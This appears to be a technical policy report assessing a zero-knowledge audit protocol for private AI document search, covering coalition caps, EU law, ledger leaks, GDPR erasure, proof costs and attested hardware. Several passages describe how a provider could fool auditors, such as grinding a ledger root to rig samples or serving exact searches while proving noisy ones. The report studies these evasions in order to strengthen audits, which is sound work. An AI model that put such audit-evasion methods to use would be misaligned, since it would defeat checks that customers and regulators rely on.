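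These accounts were copying a model's answers, not searching a private index for a document, so they do not show how many people would collude inside one company. The four-hundred-person firm can have no more colluding accounts than logins. The figures are more relevant to an index that anyone can sign up to search, such as a newspaper's archive or a manufacturer's support library, where a cap of ten would be little more than a guess.

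To spot a coalition, a provider may need information that Burnat's ledger doesn't record. Anthropic found repetitive prompts, the sort of pattern Burnat's method looks for, but it also used shared payment methods, coordinated timing and internet addresses. The ledger records timestamps but no payments or addresses. In one case, a single reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

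### Who chooses k_max?

The provider sets the limit. Burnat acknowledges that nothing in the protocol requires the provider to choose a meaningful number, and that it could declare a cap of one and pass the audit trivially.

Under the check as written, two accounts that ask similar questions form a group of two, which exceeds a cap of one. But the protocol requires only that the grouping method be agreed on, and the policy hash doesn't include the method's settings. If a provider got its auditor to agree to a threshold of 0.99 and a window of one second, the check would almost never find a group. The provider could then declare a cap of one and receive a certificate with ε = 1, while a more candid competitor that declared a cap of 400 would have to report an ε of at least 20 (this report's calculation).

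A large customer knows how many logins it has issued, so its contract could require k_max to be at least that number, counting the logins of people who joined or left during the window. No coalition of its accounts could then exceed the cap, and the customer would not need the estimate. To keep the leading term at 1 for all 400 accounts, the provider would have to give each an ε of 0.05, which takes twenty times as much noise. The shared limit on questions described earlier would protect the customer equally well without the extra noise. But small customers usually have to accept the provider's standard terms, and an open service has no fixed list of logins to count.

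On open services, identity checks make it harder for one person to run thousands of accounts, but they can't prevent ten real people from sharing their answers. Anthropic can require a suspicious account to verify its user's identity, and bans the account if the user fails. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, it found that Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Some of the resellers that supply such accounts use credentials stolen from legitimate customers, who may already have passed a check. For these checks to help the audit, the provider would also have to prove that each account in the ledger belongs to a different verified person, and Burnat's protocol includes no such proof.

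Burnat suggests that an industry consortium or a regulator could set a minimum cap, but doesn't propose a number. Companies would have some data to base one on if they followed the advice of the NSA, CISA and FBI to compare suspicious activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. Burnat also says a provider might adopt the audit voluntarily to improve its reputation, get a head start on regulation or have a record to show in court. These are reasons to have a certificate, but they don't reward a provider for choosing a high cap, which makes the certificate look worse.

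A simpler norm would take the choice of coalition size away from the provider. The formula gives a figure for every size, so each certificate could list figures for the same four sizes. With an ε of 1 per account, the leading terms for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 accounts are 1, 3.2, 10 and 32, and the auditor would add the remainders. Customers could then compare providers on equal terms and use the figure that fits their own situation (own working).

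### What European law requires

Burnat argues that the certificate fills a gap in two European laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and cites two articles from each. None of the four articles mentions coalitions of accounts or sets a value for ε.

Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to give the organisations that use it instructions covering the system's performance and limitations, and a provider could state its coalition cap in those instructions. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark AI-generated content, but it does not cover the privacy of documents in an index.

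The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, and Burnat, whose paper appeared that May, gives the approaching deadlines as a reason to adopt the audit early. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

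Even then, the firm's document search would probably not count as high-risk, although it holds personnel memos. To qualify, it would have to be meant for one of the listed purposes, such as choosing between job applicants. Data-protection law applies to the memos in any case.

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. A company's private document search is not a public platform, no matter how many customers its provider has.

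The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is one European regulator that could set a minimum cap. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Omnibus gave it sole authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. But that authority does not come with a ready-made rule about the systems' privacy settings. A minimum cap would fit better in one of the technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

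Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act lets a provider substitute a zero-knowledge proof and a list of hashes for access to its records. As Ojewale and colleagues explain, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs so that regulators can verify how the systems operated. Article 21 lets the authorities request those logs from the provider. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises.

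The ledger could still help a regulator that has the right to see the records. For example, the regulator could check the questions from March against that month's hashes to detect whether the provider had since edited an embarrassing question or the list of documents returned for it.

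## What do the ledger and the commitments themselves reveal?

A search service that adopts this audit publishes more about its customers than it otherwise would. Burnat lets anyone read the ledger, and each record shows the account, the tenant and the time of the query in plain text. A journalist who downloaded one customer firm's records for March could not read the questions, which are hashed, but could see that account 217 searched at 09:14 on 3 March, that three accounts were active past midnight for a week, and that the firm's searches doubled the day before it announced a restructuring. Burnat also treats the size of each tenant's index as publishable, so a rise of 3,000 documents from one window to the next would be visible too.

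Identical questions have identical hashes, so the journalist can also count how often a question recurs and see which accounts asked it. Encrypted-search researchers call this information the search pattern. *A Practical Framework for Storing and Searching Encrypted Data on Cloud Storage* (2023) warns that a system leaks the pattern directly if the same search always produces the same token, which allows statistical analysis. *Hiding the Access Pattern is Not Enough* (2020) deals with attacks that exploit the leak. In the firm's ledger, a hash that 150 accounts share on the last Friday of the month probably comes from a question about pay or expenses.

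The privacy limit offers no protection here, because it covers the documents and not the people who search them.

### Guessing what the hashes hide

An observer can also try to guess the questions. A fast graphics card computes about 20 billion SHA-256 hashes a second. If a program generated ten million questions about pay, illness, redundancy and disciplinary action, filling in the name of every office and every member of staff, the card could hash them all in under a thousandth of a second. Each match with a record reveals who asked that question and when (own working). A manager could use this method to find out which employees had asked how to complain about a manager. A guess fails if it differs from the real question by a single comma, so long and unusual questions are fairly safe, but short ones, such as a colleague's name, are easy to guess.

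The hash of the search result may be easier to reverse, because a small index has few possible results. Burnat does not specify how the provider encodes the top K before hashing. If the provider lists short identifiers that observers know, such as slot numbers, five documents from an index of 1,000 can form about 8 × 10¹² different sets. One card can hash them all in about seven minutes. If the list also preserves the ranking, there are 120 times as many possibilities, and hashing them takes about fourteen hours. One pass covers every record of that index, since the observer can compare each hash with all the records at once. Without the ranking, an index of 10,000 documents would take a hundred cards about five days, and one of 100,000 is too large to search this way (own working).

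The certificate's figure assumes that no more than k_max accounts pool their results. If observers can reverse the result hashes, they can see every account's results without a login, and the cap no longer limits how many accounts' results can be pooled. With a cap of ten accounts and a limit of 10,000 questions per account, the figure of 3.16 covers 100,000 results. The firm's 10,000 questions in March are well within that. But if all four hundred staff asked 1,000 questions each, an observer could collect 400,000 results, four times as many as the certificate covers (own working).

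### Testing a guess about the index

A more basic flaw is that the commitment to a tenant's documents uses no secret randomness. Burnat suggests a Merkle tree over the hashes of the document vectors, so the same documents in the same order always give the same value.

Differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring indexes. It therefore covers an attacker who knows every document but one and has two candidates for the last. In the three-document index, this attacker knows the canteen menu and the parking rules, and wants to find out whether the first slot holds the redundancy memo or a harmless notice:

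1. The attacker turns both candidates into vectors with the provider's embedder.
2. It builds one tree with the memo in the first slot and another with the notice there.
3. It compares the two roots with the published commitment.

One root matches the published value, so the attacker learns which document is in the index without querying the service. The published value has probability 1 if the memo is in the index and 0 if the notice is. The definition's inequality then becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, so δ would have to be 1, which guarantees nothing. Adding more noise to the search doesn't change this (own working).

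The attacker needs a copy of the embedder, which may be public, and vectors that match to the last digit. Ordinary embedders can give slightly different digits on different machines, which would spoil the comparison. But a zero-knowledge proof requires exact arithmetic, which anyone with the same software can reproduce (own working).

Few real attackers know 99,999 of 100,000 documents, though a former employee who kept a copy of the shared drive might come close. Each additional unknown document multiplies the number of combinations an attacker must try. With 5,000 candidates for each unknown document, two give 25 million combinations and three give 125 billion, which one graphics card can still handle. Ten give about 10³⁷, which is too many for anyone to try (own working). The flaw is therefore exploitable mainly by insiders, but the guarantee explicitly covers protection against attackers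 with that much knowledge.

Burnat's soundness theorem does not rule out this attack, because it requires the vector commitment to be binding but does not mention hiding, and its conclusion covers only the search results. Yet Burnat argues that the seed must stay secret because differential privacy applies to the results together with everything else the auditor sees. The auditor also sees the index commitment, so by that standard the guarantee fails.

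Published index sizes also reveal when a document is added or removed. The provider could either promise protection only against replacements, or pad every index to a standard capacity, such as 131,072 slots, and publish only that number. With padding, the noisy selection would have to include the empty slots, because excluding them would make the results depend on the true count (own working).

### Adding secret randomness

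The provider can stop these guessing attacks by including a long random string in every hash. For the index, it hashes each vector with its own string, so the attacker can no longer build a tree to compare. For a query, it hashes the question and the result with fresh strings and sends the strings to the account with the receipt, so the employee can still check the record. The zero-knowledge proofs still work because the provider can treat the strings as part of the hidden evidence.

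Public checking becomes slightly weaker. Outsiders can no longer see that two accounts asked the same question, so they rely entirely on the provider's proof of how it grouped similar questions. An employee who loses the string can no longer show which question a record refers to.

The noise depends on the query's hash, so the customer's software should choose the string for the question and send it with the query. Otherwise the provider could try different strings, just as it can try different timestamps (own working).

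A hash with a random string hides its contents only from attackers with limited computing power, since an unlimited attacker could try every string. Some commitments, such as Pedersen commitments, hide their contents even from an unlimited attacker. To make a Pedersen commitment, the provider computes g^m · h^ρ, where m is the message, ρ is the secret randomness, and g and h are public numbers. It then divides the result by another public number and publishes only the remainder.

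In a toy version with g = 3, h = 4 and remainders after division by 11, the message 2 with randomness 1 gives 3² × 4 = 36, which leaves 3. The message 0 with randomness 4 gives 256, which also leaves 3, and the messages 1, 3 and 4 can each produce 3 as well. An outsider who sees the 3 therefore cannot tell which of the five messages the provider chose. The same property would let a provider with unlimited computing power open the commitment to whichever message it liked. With the very large numbers used in practice, this is infeasible for today's computers, although a large quantum computer could do it.

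Even perfect hiding for the index would not make the guarantee unconditional, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could still learn about the noise seed from its hash. A certificate should therefore state that its ε holds only against attackers with limited computing power.

### Hiding who searched and when

Random strings do not conceal the account label. Replacing "login 217" with a random label helps little if the label stays the same all month. A colleague who saw the employee run one search at 09:14 could find the label in the ledger and then see the times of all the employee's other searches that month.

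Hicks and colleagues avoid this in their log of requests for personal data by giving each request a new label. They assume that the agency requesting the data and the company holding it each have a private identifier for the person concerned. The label is the company's identifier and a counter, encrypted with the agency's identifier as the key. Someone who knows both identifiers can compute the label for each counter value in turn and look it up, until one is missing from the log. The labels look random to everyone else. Because such identifiers may be short and easy to guess, Hicks and colleagues recommend passing the agency's identifier through a function designed to make guessing slow before using it as the key.

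A search provider could compute labels in much the same way from a secret it shares with each account. Neither outsiders nor an auditor without the secrets could then count an account's questions. The provider would have to prove in zero knowledge that every label belonged to a registered account and that no account had exceeded its limit. The tenant is harder to hide, because each search proof refers to one tenant's index commitment. The provider would have to prove that it had searched the right index for the account without revealing which index it was (own working).

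Publishing records in batches would hide the exact time of each query. *Aegon* (2026) describes a system for recording AI systems' licensed access to publishers' content. The system periodically publishes a signed root, and auditors request inclusion proofs for individual transactions. A search provider could similarly publish once an hour, listing that hour's records in random order and without exact times. But as with any system that publishes roots hourly, the provider could rearrange or rewrite the hour's records before publishing them.

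The number of searches in each hour would still be visible. The provider could hide this by adding dummy records until every hour had 100, but for the firm that would mean 72,000 records in thirty days instead of 10,000, each with a valid proof. It would also make omissions harder to detect, since the provider could replace a real query with a dummy (own working).

The simplest way to hide all this is to publish only the roots and show the records to auditors alone. Outsiders can still use consistency proofs to confirm that the provider has only added to the ledger, and each account can still check its own receipts. But outsiders cannot verify any of the search proofs, so they have to trust the auditor about them. Canciani and colleagues point out that when someone first makes an entry in a private ledger public, outsiders cannot check it against the rest of the ledger. Publishing the roots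 in advance solves this for single entries. The provider should still add random strings to the hashes, because otherwise the auditor could use the guessing attacks.

### Erasing data from an append-only ledger

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when an organisation no longer needs it. But an append-only ledger is designed to make removing data difficult.

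The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, adopted its final guidance on such ledgers, *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, in July 2026. The guidelines apply only in part to a ledger that a single company creates and controls, as Burnat's provider does. But the EDPB expects such a company to assess whether it needs the ledger, and suggests that it may find the recommended safeguards useful.

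Under the guidelines, account identifiers are personal data if someone could realistically use them to identify a person. A hash of personal data is still personal data, and a hash without a secret key or random string generally gives too little protection on a public blockchain. Burnat's ledger publishes both account identifiers and such hashes. The EDPB also limits public blockchains to cases where at least one of the purposes requires public access. A search provider would struggle to show this, since an auditor can check the records in private (own reading).

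A hash made with a secret random string may be personal data for some holders but not others. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) follow *EDPS v SRB*, a ruling by the EU's highest court that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The hash of an employee's question would be personal data for the provider, which has the string, but could be anonymous for a stranger.

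Whether published data can identify someone depends partly on who is likely to read it. In an earlier case about a press release, the court considered what investigative journalists could work out. Readers of a public ledger might include colleagues who know who uses login 217. An auditor that processes the records on the provider's behalf also cannot rely on not knowing who the users are, because the draft applies the provider's perspective to both.

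These rules may change. According to *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, the consultation on the anonymisation draft ran until 30 October 2026. The European Commission has also proposed rewriting the definition of personal data to reflect the *SRB* ruling. National Law Review reports that the EDPB and the EU's data-protection supervisor expressed "marked unease" about the proposal in February.

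In its blockchain guidelines, the EDPB suggests that deleting the secret randomness may substitute for deleting the record. For a hash with a random string, it says that nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data once the string is deleted, provided that the string was well chosen and never leaked, and that the hash function remains unbroken. For a perfectly hiding commitment, it says that nobody can recover or even recognise the data once both the data and the randomness are deleted. The EDPB also advises against putting plain, encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain, because erasing and correcting it is so difficult. Perfectly hiding commitments are therefore the safest choice for a provider, but they don't guarantee compliance. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) declined requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant.

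Some critics wanted the law to make more allowance for blockchains. Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected that the draft overlooked the permanence of blockchain records when it suggested that an organisation might have to delete an entire chain. The final version keeps that warning for systems whose designers did not plan for deletion, and adds that technical impossibility does not excuse breaking the law.

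Suppose the employee with login 217 leaves the firm in April and asks for their searches to be erased. The provider deletes its copies of the questions and results, along with the random strings for those records. Without those strings, nobody can test guesses against the old commitments, even on copies of the ledger that outsiders have downloaded. The ledger entries stay in place, so every root and all other inclusion proofs still work. But a plain account label or an exact time would survive on the downloaded copies, so the provider has to disguise both before publishing anything.

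Each document also needs its own secret random string in the commitment. If the provider erases a memo about a former employee, March's index commitment still covers it. If that commitment used no secret randomness, anyone with copies of the memo and the other documents could confirm that the memo was once in the index. The provider can prevent this by deleting the memo's random string along with the memo.

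Each record and document needs its own string. If the provider derived them all from one master key, it could not erase one person's data without making everybody else's records impossible to check. The firm's gateway, the auditor and the employee may also have saved the strings, and any that did would have to delete their copies (own working).

A dishonest provider could abuse erasure to destroy evidence. It could answer 200 questions without noise, then claim that the people who asked them had requested deletion. To prevent this, the provider should delete nothing until the window has closed and the auditor has finished. The GDPR normally allows one month to answer a request, with up to two more in complex cases. If a request arrives on the first day of a monthly window, that month ends before the audit begins, so the provider would need an extension or shorter windows (own working).

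The EDPB also does not accept a ledger's lifetime as the default period for keeping personal data. The provider would therefore have to set a date for deleting all of a window's random strings, even if nobody requested deletion. If a regulator questioned March's verdict after that date, the list of commitments would still be intact, but nobody could open them.

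## What does the audit cost, and are there cheaper ways to check?

For an index of 100,000 documents, Burnat estimates that the provider needs about nine seconds to prove one search and the auditor about eight milliseconds to check the proof. Checking time stays roughly constant, but proving time grows in line with the index:

| Documents in the index | Equations in the proof | Proving time | Proving time if the proof repeats every multiplication |
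|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98,000 | 0.1 s | 0.9 s |
| 10,000 | 890,000 | 0.9 s | 8.6 s |
| 100,000 | 8.8 million | 8.8 s | 86 s |
| 1,000,000 | 88 million | 88 s | 856 s |

The third column assumes that the provider uses the random-weights check described earlier. Burnat estimated the figures by counting equations and allowing about a microsecond for each, and did not time a working prover. The estimates assume Groth16, a common proof system with very short proofs.

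The equation count looks low. It allows 88 equations per document to cover both the noise and the ranking. One SHA-256 hash takes roughly 25,000 equations in a proof of this kind. If the sampler used SHA-256 to generate its random bits, and each hash supplied the bits for eight documents, the noise alone would need about 3,000 equations per document. Hash functions designed for proofs need far fewer (own working).

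The count also seems to leave out the embedder. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a run of GPT-2 Small on 16 tokens took 104 seconds with 32 processor threads. GPT-2 Small has 124 million weights, nearly four times as many as the embedder in Burnat's largest test, so the embedder might add almost half a minute to each proof on similar hardware (own working). Newer provers that run on graphics cards are much faster.

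Groth16 also needs a setup step before the first proof. In Burnat's model, this setup takes 4.4 seconds for 100,000 documents. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers from the setup can forge proofs, so the provider must not run it alone.

Even so, if nine seconds per question is roughly right, auditing the four-hundred-person firm takes little computing. Proving its 10,000 questions from March would take one machine about 24 hours. A service that answers a million questions a day from indexes of this size would need 102 machines running around the clock (own working).

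### What a sample can catch

Burnat considers full verification too expensive for a large service and proposes that the auditor check a random sample. As explained earlier, if a fraction β of the records breaks the rules, s random records miss every violation with probability (1 − β)^s. This is at most e^(−βs), so to keep it below η, the auditor needs

s = ln(1/η) / β.

For β = 1% and η = 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million), this gives 13.86 / 0.01, or about 1,400 records. Checking them takes 11 seconds, regardless of the ledger's length.

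The same sample has only a 0.14% chance of including one particular bad record among a million. Burnat acknowledges that sampling misses rare violations.

Sampling across the whole service also gives any one customer little assurance. At a million questions a day, the monthly ledger has 30 million records, of which 10,000 belong to the firm. A sample of 1,400 contains, on average, about half a record from the firm. A provider that left the noise out of every search by the firm's staff would have a 63% chance of passing. To give each customer the formula's level of assurance, the auditor would have to draw 1,400 records per customer (own working).

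The auditor could check every proof, since one machine can verify a million of them in about 2.2 hours at eight milliseconds each. Generating the proofs takes most of the computation, and sampling doesn't reduce it, because Burnat's provider has to put a proof in every record before anyone knows which records the auditor will check (own working).

### Proving only the records the auditor picks

The provider would save far more by leaving the proofs out of the ledger and producing them only for the sampled records. Proving 1,400 searches takes about 3.4 hours on one machine, compared with 102 machine-days for a million searches (own working). *V3DB* and the billing protocol TokenProv can already produce proofs only on request.

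Deferring proofs is safe only if the provider has no choices left when the auditor asks for one. The embedder, the seed and the noise scale are fixed before the window opens. At query time, each record must also fix the account, the tenant, the question, the customer's random number, the timestamp, the version of the index and the result. Together these determine the search, so only one result is correct. If the record left out the result, the provider could answer from an exact search and compute the noisy result later, for the sampled records only (own working).

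The served search must also use the same whole-number arithmetic as the proof. Otherwise, a rounding difference could swap the fifth- and sixth-ranked documents, and an honest provider could not prove its own result.

The provider must keep the questions, the random strings, the seed and every version of the index until the audit ends. If it cannot produce a proof for a record, the auditor should count that record as a violation. Otherwise, a provider could always pass by blaming a disk failure for the missing proofs, since a sample of 1,400 contains only about 14 bad records when 1% of records are bad (own working).

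The auditor must draw the sample after the ledger closes, using randomness that the provider cannot influence. Deriving the sample from the final root would let anyone repeat the draw, but it would also let the provider rig it. The provider could add an invented query as the last record, compute the root and check the resulting sample, then change the invented query and repeat until the sample contained no bad records. With 1% of records bad, it would need about 1.3 million tries to get a clean sample of 1,400. Each try can stop at the first bad record, usually within about a hundred draws, so a graphics card could finish the job in under a second (own working).

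In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) carried out this attack on their own protocol for proving parts of a language model's calculation. On GPT-2, each try took 12.5 milliseconds. Even when the sample included ten of the 25 parts, the attacker needed three tries on average to hide two false parts.

Their remedy is a strict order of events. An independent service first records exactly one set of commitments for each audit. After that, the auditor supplies a random number, or both sides use a public random value whose publication time they agreed on in advance. A provider would regain its advantage if it could register several versions and choose one afterwards, or restart the audit after an unlucky draw. A query ledger therefore needs one final root, recorded before a single draw that cannot be repeated.

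### Test questions in disguise

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose to catch providers that run a smaller language model than advertised, or store its numbers less precisely, by auditing a small number of requests:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the advertised model at full precision.
2. For every request, it stores the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, called logits, and sends a hash of them with the answer. This takes about a kilobyte per token.
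3. The auditor sends questions that look like an ordinary customer's. As soon as an answer and its hash arrive, the auditor reveals who it is and asks for a proof.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model over the same answer and proves how far the stored scores are from the correct ones.

An exact match is impossible because graphics cards do not always add numbers in the same order, so honest runs differ slightly. One different token could also change the rest of the answer. The reference model therefore has to follow the service's tokens, and the proof measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities at each step. If the service gave "yes" 70% and "no" 30%, and the reference gives them 65% and 35%, the distance is 0.05.

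For the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens in honest runs, at 1.7% when the service stored numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, and at 11% when it substituted a model with 8 billion weights.

A single answer is often too short to reveal that the provider has changed the model or its number format. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms below one in 100,000, an audit of one answer caught the 8-bit format 1.3% to 10.3% of the time and a smaller model 42% to 99% of the time. Guo and colleagues tested too few questions to observe false alarms that rare, so they estimated the rate by fitting a statistical model to the most extreme results from runs where nothing had been changed.

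The main example assumes that the provider cheats on 10% of requests and that an audit catches a bad answer only 1% of the time. Each audit has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, and about 3,000 audits raise the chance to 95%. In a variant, the auditor makes 3,000 checks a day and rejects the provider after four suspicious answers. An honest provider then fails on fewer than one day in ten million, while the cheating provider fails on at least 30% of days and is very unlikely to pass every day for a month.

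Storing and hashing the scores slowed the service by 0.3% to 1.0%, excluding the proofs. The prototype repeats the calculation on an attested processor instead of using a cryptographic prover. This takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. At that rate, 3,000 audits take as long as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary requests. That is negligible for a service with billions of requests a day, but a service with a million would spend more time on the audits than on answering requests (own working).

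The method is practical only if the provider cheats often. If the provider cheated on 0.1% of requests instead of 10%, the auditor would need about 300,000 audits. The method also depends on the provider not recognising the auditor. With a query ledger, the auditor doesn't need a disguise, because it can pick from questions that real customers have already asked. Search proofs are also exact, so every bad record in the sample fails the check. To catch cheating on 10% of queries with 95% probability, the auditor needs 29 records instead of 3,000 (own working).

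Guo and colleagues also assume that providers won't spend extra computing power to deceive the auditor. This is reasonable when a provider cheats to save money, but it excludes the trick described earlier, in which a search provider runs an exact search for the answer and a noisy one for the ledger.

### Proving part of an answer

Lim and Yong's protocol checks a random sample of the computation behind a single answer. A language model runs as a long series of layers, which the protocol cuts into chunks. The provider commits to the numbers that pass from each chunk to the next. The auditor then picks chunks at random, and the provider proves that it computed them correctly, along with the chunks that take in the question and produce the answer.

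On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, committing to everything and proving seven of 47 chunks took 277 seconds, while proving all 47 took 1,256 seconds. Checking the proofs took 1.7 seconds for seven chunks and 17.7 seconds for all 47. Lim and Yong also completed one run of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, limited to eight tokens. Proving five of its 163 chunks took 21 minutes, and checking took 46 seconds. The model first had to calculate its answer in the whole-number arithmetic that the proof requires, which took 13.5 hours.

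Two of the five chunks were the compulsory ones at the ends, and the auditor picked the other three at random from 161. If one of those 161 was false, it had a 1.9% chance of being in the sample. If every answer had the same false chunk, it would take 37 independent audits to have a 50% chance of finding it and 160 to have a 95% chance. Lim and Yong calculate that, even if someone audits every answer, the penalty for cheating must be more than 53.7 times the gain to deter it.

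This approach works poorly for private search. A provider that wants to favour one document has to falsify only that document's score. If the proof covered the scores in a hundred blocks and the auditor picked five, the auditor would miss the false block 95% of the time. It is better to check fewer searches in full (own working).

Putting several requests into one proof, as Lim and Yong did, would also reduce the time needed to prove the embedder's work. They found that proving time depended much more on the number of weights than on the amount of text. Doubling the text from eight tokens to sixteen raised TinyLlama's proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. Proving twelve requests together took 182 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 separately. In their protocol, the twelve requests also share one random draw, which weakens the audit. A search provider could avoid this weakness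 by proving the embedder's work in full for all 1,400 sampled questions at once (own working).

Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, which funded the research and plans to use the protocol in its own network. They don't claim that their prototype is zero-knowledge, so it could reveal something about the calculation to the auditor.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower overhead. The provider commits to a model's intermediate results and later opens the ones that the verifier selects. For Llama 2, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and the verifier's work took 0.12% of that time. But opening a commitment confirms only that a number has not changed since the provider committed to it, not that the advertised model produced it.

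### What it costs to prove a whole answer

Burnat's guarantee covers only the search. To show that the promised language model also wrote the answer, the provider would have to prove a much larger calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why such proofs are slow. AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while proofs use whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits with a different kind of arithmetic. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, and these can take up far more memory than the model.

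However, costs have fallen quickly. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves complete generated texts from small models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) produces proofs for a model with 32 billion weights on one graphics card, and describes FlashProve, a recent system from Anthropic. The table compares these systems with zkLLM, a 2024 system, using the figure Xia and colleagues give for it.

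| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Seconds per token (own working) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | one Nvidia A100 | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million weights | processor server | 174 tokens a minute | 0.34 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 0.023 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, about 16 billion used per token | one Nvidia H100 | 111 tokens a second, in batches | 0.009 |

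The systems prove slightly different things, so the last column is only a rough guide. FlashProve normally checks one token of an answer, the one that follows the supplied text. Sable checks every generated token, along with the random choices between likely words and the point where the answer stops.

Solberg puts the price of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, and says the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the same tokens with the whole-number version of the model. If each of the firm's questions, with its retrieved documents and answer, came to about 4,000 tokens, proving all 10,000 answers from March would cost around $640 and take one graphics card eleven days (own calculation).

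The provider would have to serve that whole-number version, because the proof does not cover the original. The two versions had the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On the two Qwen3 models that Solberg also tested, the whole-number version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

Sable's proofs are also unsuitable for private documents. They are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. In a search service, the computation being proved includes the text of the retrieved documents, so the auditor could learn something about that text too. FlashProve's proofs do hide the weights. But even a perfect proof of the answer would not extend the privacy limit to the answer itself, because it could still quote the memo (own working).

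### Trusting a chip instead of a proof

Attested hardware can avoid the computation needed for these proofs. The processor prevents the machine's owner from reading or changing a running program's memory. It also signs a statement containing a hash of the program, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If an expert has read the search software and confirmed that it adds noise before choosing documents, a customer who sees that software's hash in a valid statement has good reason to believe that its searches follow the rule. Guo and colleagues cite a measurement of about 20% overhead for language models on Nvidia's H100. If search had a similar overhead, a ten-millisecond search would take twelve milliseconds and need no nine-second proof (own working).

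A hash is useful only if people can find out which software it belongs to, and a provider could still give one customer a special version. Public software logs address both problems. Apple uses one for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple enters the hash of every production release in an append-only log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. The customer's device encrypts each request so that only servers running a logged release can read it.

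Google's 2025 work on "provably private insights" is closer to Burnat's problem, because Google has to show that software added noise. Google wants to know what people use certain AI features for without reading their data. Phones encrypt the data so that only approved software on attested hardware can decrypt it. On that hardware, a language model sorts the data into categories, and the software adds noise to the totals before releasing them. Outsiders can inspect the published code and check a public log for the versions that Google has approved.

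These logs list software releases, not queries, so they avoid the privacy and erasure problems of a query ledger, but auditors can't use them to check whether accounts worked together or asked too many questions. The attested software could enforce a limit, for instance by refusing a tenant's questions after the first 10,000 each month. It would need protection against a provider resetting the count by restarting the software from an old saved copy (own working).

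Encrypting the documents so that only the attested software can read them, as suggested earlier, would also rule out a second, exact search for the answer. This would work only if the language model ran on the same protected hardware and the employees' software accepted answers only from that hardware (own working).

In return, customers have to trust the manufacturer to design the chip properly and keep its master keys safe. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *VeriLLM* that this puts trust in a few companies' proprietary designs, and they mention attacks that infer secrets from the timing of memory operations. Researchers have repeatedly broken such hardware, and some have extracted the keys that processors use to sign their statements. With a stolen key, a provider could run a search without noise and sign a statement that it had run the approved software. Attacks that need physical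 access are a particular concern because the provider or its hosting company has the machine.

### Repeating the search during the audit

Repeating a calculation usually takes much less computation than proving that it was done correctly. Wang and colleagues estimate that checking a language model's answer by repeating the calculation takes about 1% of the original work, because the checker already has the whole answer and can process all the words in parallel instead of producing them one at a time. Their protocol relies on most checkers being honest, and the checkers need the model.

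A search auditor cannot repeat a search without the documents, the question and the secret seed, but it could send a program to repeat the search instead. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor that runs on attested hardware and inspects a company's private files. Both sides can examine the auditor's software beforehand. The outside party may ask about 40 questions, and each reply can only be "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Four possible replies carry two bits, so a full session reveals at most about 80 bits. Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers, asking, for instance, whether the code implements the method that the paper describes.

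An audit of private search would not need an AI model to make judgements. The provider would give the attested program the documents, the seed and the sampled questions. The program would check them against the commitments and ledger records, repeat each search and report only whether the results matched. At ten milliseconds per search, it could repeat 1,400 searches in about 14 seconds and a million in under three hours, not counting the time to run the embedder. Only the audit needs the special hardware, so the service could keep running on ordinary machines (own working).

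If someone had broken the hardware's security, the program's verdict would be worthless, but the commitments and the ledger would still be sound. The auditor could therefore also ask for zero-knowledge proofs of 29 random records. Burnat estimates that these would take a little over four minutes to produce for an index of 100,000 documents. They would have a 95% chance of exposing a provider that had broken the rules in a tenth of its records (own working).
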